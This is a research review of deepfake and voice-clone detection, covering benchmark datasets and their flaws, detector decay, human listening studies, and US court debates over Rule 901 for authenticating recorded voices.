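A detector can score well without learning anything about deepfakes if the fake clips in a dataset share an accidental clue. In FakeAVCeleb, a popular older dataset, clips with fake audio start with a short silence that real clips lack. Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, checked the first version of DeepSpeak for the same flaw. They trained a detector with one type of fake left out, tested it on that type, and repeated the test after cutting the opening silence. They measured AUC, which is 100% if a detector ranks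 every fake above every real clip and 50% if it ranks them at random.

Only the lip-syncs had the flaw. Without the silence, one model's AUC fell from 97% to 89% on VideoRetalking clips and from 99% to 94% on Wav2Lip clips. The largest fall on FakeAVCeleb was 46 points. Starting each training clip at a random moment removed most of the effect, and also spacing the video frames more widely removed almost all of it. Klemt and colleagues still recommended DeepSpeak as a benchmark, but their finding means that a high score from a detector trained on the lip-syncs is somewhat suspect unless its developers took this precaution.

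Researchers can also use the two versions to measure how quickly a detector goes out of date. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), Richings, Leblanc and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London trained a detector on the pictures in version 1.1, without the sound. It caught 98.7% of the fakes in that version but only 64.2% of those in version 2.0. The researchers attribute the fall to six months of progress in deepfakes, although the dates they give for the two versions are about eight months apart.

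Age is not the only cause of this large fall. Just over half of the fakes in the version 2.0 test are avatars, a type that version 1.1 does not contain. The detector was therefore tested on a new kind of fake as well as better examples of the old kinds, as also happens outside the laboratory. The same design, when trained on version 2.0, caught 99.2% of that version's fakes. With videos of about 100 people, training a new detector worked better than updating the old one. With smaller collections, updating worked better. A laboratory can therefore catch up fairly quickly, but only after someone has collected many of the new fakes.

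By September 2026, DeepSpeak looked easy compared with clips from newer generators. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators, which create the whole scene and not just a face, to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged muted five-second clips from three datasets.

| Dataset | Fakes caught | Real clips recognised |
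|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| DeepSpeak, version 2 | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% |

Volunteers called 52.6% of the fake DF26 clips fake, but only 24% of the real ones. The two rates would have been about equal if they had seen no difference, so Shykula and colleagues understate the volunteers' performance when they describe 52.6% as barely above chance. Averaged over real and fake clips, accuracy was 64% on DF26 and 71% on DeepSpeak. Detection rates also varied widely by generator. People caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine but only 25.2% from one version of LTX, about the rate expected if those clips had looked entirely real.

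Shykula and colleagues also ran nine published detectors on DF26, and the best reached an AUC of only 69.7%. All nine had been trained on FaceForensics++, a dataset from 2019. When the group retrained the strongest detector on clips from a single new generator, its AUC rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Google's Veo, though its training data included no clips from either. It did not improve on Kling, and training on clips from LTX instead made the average slightly worse. Old training data therefore caused much of the failure, but retraining on one new generator does not reliably fix it. DF26 has no sound, so these results do not apply directly to cloned voices.

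### Audio detectors in late 2026

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025), a review by a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, identifies two problems with audio detectors as fundamental. A detector may meet speech from a kind of generator that did not exist when it was trained, and every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. King kept this assessment in a lightly revised edition of November 2026.

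Recent results support both points. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), Barrington, Bohacek and Farid recorded 200 video calls, totaling 37 hours, in which a person talked with an AI agent that had a synthetic face and voice. They tested four audio detectors from other groups on the separated voices. The best, DF-Arena-1B, had an EER of 23% on agents from one company and 26% on agents from another. With an EER of 23%, the phone company in the earlier example would get about 300 false alarms for every true one. At its normal setting, the detector was right 60% of the time on the first company's agents and 49% on the second's. Barrington and Farid have a commercial interest in better detectors, so the test is not wholly independent, but the recordings are public and anyone can repeat it.

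In November 2026, Raza, Hafez and colleagues published *MOZAIC*, an independent test led from the Vector Institute in Canada. They altered the face, the voice, both or neither in clips of 1,000 people. To change the voices, they used Seed-VC, a program that replaces the speaker but keeps the words and their timing. They also passed the real voices through a similar final processing step so that a model could not recognise the fakes by traces of that step alone.

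General-purpose AI models did badly when Raza and colleagues asked 12 of them which part of each clip was fake. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly identified 43.6% of the clips with only a fake picture and 7.5% of those with only a fake voice. A chatbot's answer that a suspicious voice message is real is therefore weak evidence.

Purpose-built detectors did far better after training on the dataset, and the best classified 98.4% of clips correctly. Its accuracy fell to 78.3% when Raza and colleagues left one face-swap program out of training and tested it on that program's fakes. They could not run the same experiment for voices because every fake voice in the dataset came from Seed-VC.

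## Whether people can hear a voice clone, and Barrington's public advice, 2024 to 2026

Detection software is little help to someone who has just answered the phone, because most of it works on recordings after the event, and software that monitored every call live would create privacy problems. People who suspect a voice clone therefore have to judge it by ear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) measured how well people can do this in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*.

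The first version, which Barrington and Farid (2024) released under the same title, limited its main claim to clips of less than 20 seconds. Emily Cooper, a vision scientist at Berkeley, is also an author of a later preprint, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024). Its headline results match those in the final paper, which appeared in the journal Scientific Reports in March 2025.

### Two questions for 604 listeners

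The voices belonged to the 220 people in the first version of DeepSpeak. ElevenLabs cloned each voice from two recorded passages, and the clone then repeated that person's other recordings word for word. Speech-recognition software first transcribed any unscripted answers. Listeners heard clips that lasted 5.4 seconds on average, and the longest was almost 53 seconds.

The 604 listeners were recruited online, and all passed four hidden attention checks. In the identity study, 304 of them heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. When both clips were real and came from one person, the median listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener said "same" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so listeners were not answering "same" to everything.

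Taken as rough rates, the medians imply that listeners said "same" about nine times as often for two real clips of one person as for clips of two similar strangers. Recognising a caller's voice is therefore good evidence that the caller isn't a stranger who happens to sound similar. But listeners said "same" only 1.2 times as often for two real clips of one person as for a real clip and a clone, so recognising the voice is almost no evidence against a clone.

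In the naturalness study, the other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. Both rates are above chance, but about a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones.

As with the detectors, the reliability of a single verdict depends on how common clones are. Out of 100 clones and 100 real clips, listeners would judge about 61 of the clones and 33 of the real clips to be fake, so a verdict of "fake" would be right 65% of the time and a verdict of "real" 63% of the time. If only one call in ten used a clone, a verdict of "fake" would be right 17% of the time. If the phone company in the earlier example had people screen its million calls, they would catch 608 of the 1,000 clones and wrongly judge about 326,000 real callers to be fake.

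Nobody told the identity group that some voices might be AI-generated, so their situation was closer to an ordinary phone call. The naturalness group knew that some voices were real and some fake, had heard two examples of each, and had nothing else to attend to. Barrington and colleagues point out that people may do worse in daily life, when they are less attentive. But the listeners were judging strangers, and people may do better with voices they know. The 60.8% is therefore not an estimate of the share of scam calls people would spot.

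### Longer clips and unscripted speech

Listeners in the naturalness study were more accurate on longer clips and on unscripted speech. Because unscripted clips also tended to be longer, the group tried to separate the two effects in a small follow-up with 30 new listeners. It used 25 new clips, including longer scripted ones, shorter unscripted ones, and some in which the speaker read a question aloud and answered it. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted clips and 83% for those that combined both.

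The follow-up is weak evidence that either clip length or scripting affects accuracy. When the group analysed the two together, neither was statistically significant. Scripting on its own was not significant in the preprint but was in the final paper, although the three medians are identical in both. The correlation between length and accuracy was only 0.245. Barrington and colleagues report it as significant (p < 0.001) and say they calculated it from the average accuracy for each clip, but a correlation of that size across 25 clips would not be significant. They call their conclusion provisional and say it needs a larger dataset.

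From these results they advise people to keep a suspicious caller talking, for example by asking open-ended questions. This is easy and could well help, but the experiments leave some doubt. The clones were reading transcripts, whereas a scammer who speaks live through voice-changing software supplies real hesitations and a natural rhythm, so the advantage of unscripted speech may disappear. In the identity study, longer clips also made listeners more likely to say "same person". That analysis pooled real pairs with clone pairs, so it can't show whether a longer call makes a clone more convincing, but it is a reason for caution. An open-ended question might still work because a stranger may not know the answer, though the group did not test this.

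The listeners also described what they had listened for. They mentioned background noise 79 times across both studies, but it had no significant effect on performance, and Barrington and colleagues suggest ignoring it. The most accurate fifth of the naturalness listeners mentioned the pace of speech more often than the least accurate fifth, who relied on breathing as much as on inflection. Listeners never misjudged six of the clips, all of which were real. Five of the six were unscripted, and the clips contained mouth clicks, "um"s and audible background noise.

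According to *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to AI-generated speech after a short training session, but the listeners still could not tell it from real speech. The researchers hope more specialised training could teach people to use those differences in brain response.

### How other listeners have done

Barrington and colleagues cite three earlier studies that reported accuracies of 70%, 73% and 80%, while the average in their own study was 64%. The clones in the earlier studies did not come from the best commercial services, so better cloning is a plausible reason for the lower accuracy, although the clips and speakers also differed.

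Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could barely tell clones from real voices. They collected their data in October 2024 with the same ElevenLabs cloning feature, so their clones were not much newer, but they made each one from about four minutes of speech. They played single sentences by 40 real speakers and 40 clones to 50 British listeners, then repeated the test with 50 others and added 40 generic AI voices that imitated no particular person. The first row of the table shows the Berkeley naturalness study, and the other two show these experiments.

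| Experiment | Clones judged to be AI | Real voices judged to be real | How often "fake" is right if half the clips are clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 listeners, unedited recordings | 60.8% | 67.4% | 65% |
| 50 listeners, cleaned recordings | 42% | 62% | 53% |
| 50 listeners, cleaned recordings, generic AI voices mixed in | 30% | 72% | 52% |

The cleaning probably explains part of the gap. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, background noise and other sounds from every clip, and used real recordings without stumbles. This removed some of the sounds that had marked the six easiest Berkeley clips as human. These results are closer to a worst case, because a real caller's voice would not be cleaned this way, although a scammer could clean up a clone.

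They also found that judgments of real voices depend on the other voices in the test. Listeners judged the same 40 human recordings to be human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic AI voices, but only 62% when the others were clones. The Berkeley figure of 67.4% also depends on the mix of clips in its test.

In a larger 2026 study, Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts. Participants' accuracy on audio was at chance, and they too readily accepted synthetic audio as genuine. Legal training made no difference, and participants' confidence gave little indication of whether they were right. The study's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

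### Voice recordings as evidence

Gary Schildhorn answered a call from what sounded like his son, panicking, in jail after a car accident. A second caller, posing as a lawyer, told him how to pay a $9,000 bond. He was preparing the payment when his real son rang. *AI-Generated Voice Evidence Poses Dangers in Court* (Wexler, Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) uses his experience to argue that US courts rely too much on listeners to identify a voice. Barrington is named as an author, but her website note, *Our Work in Lawfare* (2025), describes the article as written by Cooper, Farid and the Berkeley law professor Rebecca Wexler about the group's research.

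Wexler and colleagues criticize Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A party that offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine, which is a low standard. Under Rule 901(b)(5), the opinion of a witness who knows the speaker's voice "satisfies" that standard. Wexler and colleagues say a judge would arguably have to admit the recording based on that opinion, even if the other side had reliable forensic proof that it was fake.

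They propose adding the word "may" to the rule, so that its examples list evidence that "may" satisfy the requirement. Judges could then exclude a recording if there were compelling proof against it. The change would apply to every kind of evidence on the list and keep the low standard, so they think it would not burden the parties or let judges take over the jury's role.

The identity study supports the central premise, since listeners trying to recognize a speaker hardly distinguish the real voice from its clone. Wexler and colleagues admit that the listeners did not know the speakers, whereas a witness in court would. They also slightly overstate one result in writing that one in four participants were fooled by every clone in the study. Each participant heard only one of ten batches, so the figure refers only to the clones in that batch.

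A harder problem for the proposal is obtaining the compelling proof. Judges in the Florida State study could not hear the difference any better than other people, so they would need an expert or software, and detectors still make many errors on unfamiliar recordings. The extra discretion would have a limited benefit, mainly in cases with good independent evidence of forgery, but the change would have few drawbacks.

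Audrey Mitchell writes in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that Wexler used to criticize changing Rule 901 specifically for generative AI but now wants a change. The positions are compatible because the change Wexler wants, adding the word "may", is not specific to AI.

The federal judiciary has not adopted the proposal. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided that, at least for now, deepfakes did not justify amending Rule 901, because courts had rarely had to deal with them. In a survey by the judiciary's research centre, only 15 judges out of 931 respondents reported having done so, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). This is a fair argument against urgency, though the survey can't include fakes that nobody noticed.

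The committee is keeping draft Rule 901(c) in reserve. Someone who claims that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, and a witness who recognises the voice would not ordinarily be enough. The committee's explanation is close to the one in Lawfare, that a person with knowledge "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is a deepfake. But the draft covers only generative AI and raises the standard of proof, which Wexler and colleagues wanted to leave unchanged. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make the first step easier by requiring only a specific, articulable reason for suspicion.

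The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the draft was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. For now, testimony from a witness who knows the voice still satisfies the federal rule.

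### Old harms and the liar's dividend

In public, Barrington describes deepfakes as a larger version of old problems. She told RWC Pulse in August 2026 that people have altered content to support a story for hundreds of years, and that AI has made this faster and easier to do on a large scale. She lists political disinformation, fraud, wartime propaganda and non-consensual imagery as the main harms.

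In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician had made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, whose cloning service cost as little as $5 a month. Regulators fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million and the telecommunications company that carried it $1 million. In a separate fraud in Hong Kong, a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

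The robocall is good evidence that such an attempt is cheap, but weaker evidence that it can swing an election. Biden won the primary anyway, as a write-in candidate, and Barrington and colleagues don't estimate how many people stayed at home. The Hong Kong fraud, by contrast, caused a large and definite loss with one call. Barrington and colleagues also cite a large study in which people told real political speeches from fabricated ones at least 80% of the time, although they did worse with the sound alone. Most listeners know a leading politician's voice and manner well, so a leading politician may be harder to fake than a stranger.

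Barrington answers this objection by arguing that disinformation does harm even when people only half believe it, because it leaves them unsure what to trust. This is plausible but hard to test, since a general loss of trust may not show up in the result of any one election.

She connects it to the liar's dividend, the benefit liars get from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake when fakes are very common. The listener experiments give this worry some support. People in the Berkeley study called a third of the genuine voices fake, although they had been told to expect fakes, and the Florida State participants were too ready to dismiss genuine video.

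Courts have some protection against the tactic. The evidence committee notes that judges can already exclude general claims that nothing is trustworthy any more. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes a case in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a sexual abuse conviction that rested partly on a video. The defence suggested the video might be a deepfake but offered no evidence of manipulation. Police never found the device that recorded it, but the victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court accepted this as sufficient authentication.

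### What Barrington advises

Barrington calls detection "kind of an arms race". She says no single flaw reveals every fake, and her group expects its tools to become outdated as the generators improve.

In her GetReal profile, she adds that software should not try to catch all AI-generated content. She thinks that labelling digital art or a game as fake helps nobody, and that the internet will never again be free of AI-generated material. She would rather people ask what is real or human, and when that matters, such as when a caller claims to be a relative. China's labelling rules take nearly the opposite approach. The description of her 2026 interview on the podcast Pondering AI, *Verifiably Authentic with Sarah Barrington*, similarly moves from "real or fake?" to the effects of synthetic media on culture, identity and trust.

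Barrington advises people to step back from the content and ask who posted it, why and how. She told RWC Pulse that this takes five seconds and can protect people from "most cases of disinformation and fraud and anything else that might affect us."

This advice is sensible for posts on social media. One of her examples is a fake advertisement in which Taylor Swift promotes Le Creuset cookware, and a glance at the account behind such an advertisement may be enough to expose it. The same goes for a dramatic war video that no established news outlet has reported. The advice doesn't depend on spotting flaws, so better generators won't make it obsolete. It is also less likely than a general warning to make people distrust genuine material.

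Barrington gives no figures for "most cases", though, and the claim is weaker for the kinds of fraud she describes, because an impostor supplies a false context along with the false voice. In Hong Kong, the answer to "who?" appeared to be the chief financial officer, and requests for payment are a normal part of a finance worker's job. Schildhorn's callers had a ready explanation for why his son needed money. A separate call from his son exposed them. Calling a relative or colleague back on a known number would provide the same check, and although it takes longer than five seconds, it works however good the clone is.

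Checking the context does little to protect victims of non-consensual sexual imagery, which Barrington says was a disaster even before AI. The pictures can humiliate someone even if everyone who sees them knows they are fake.
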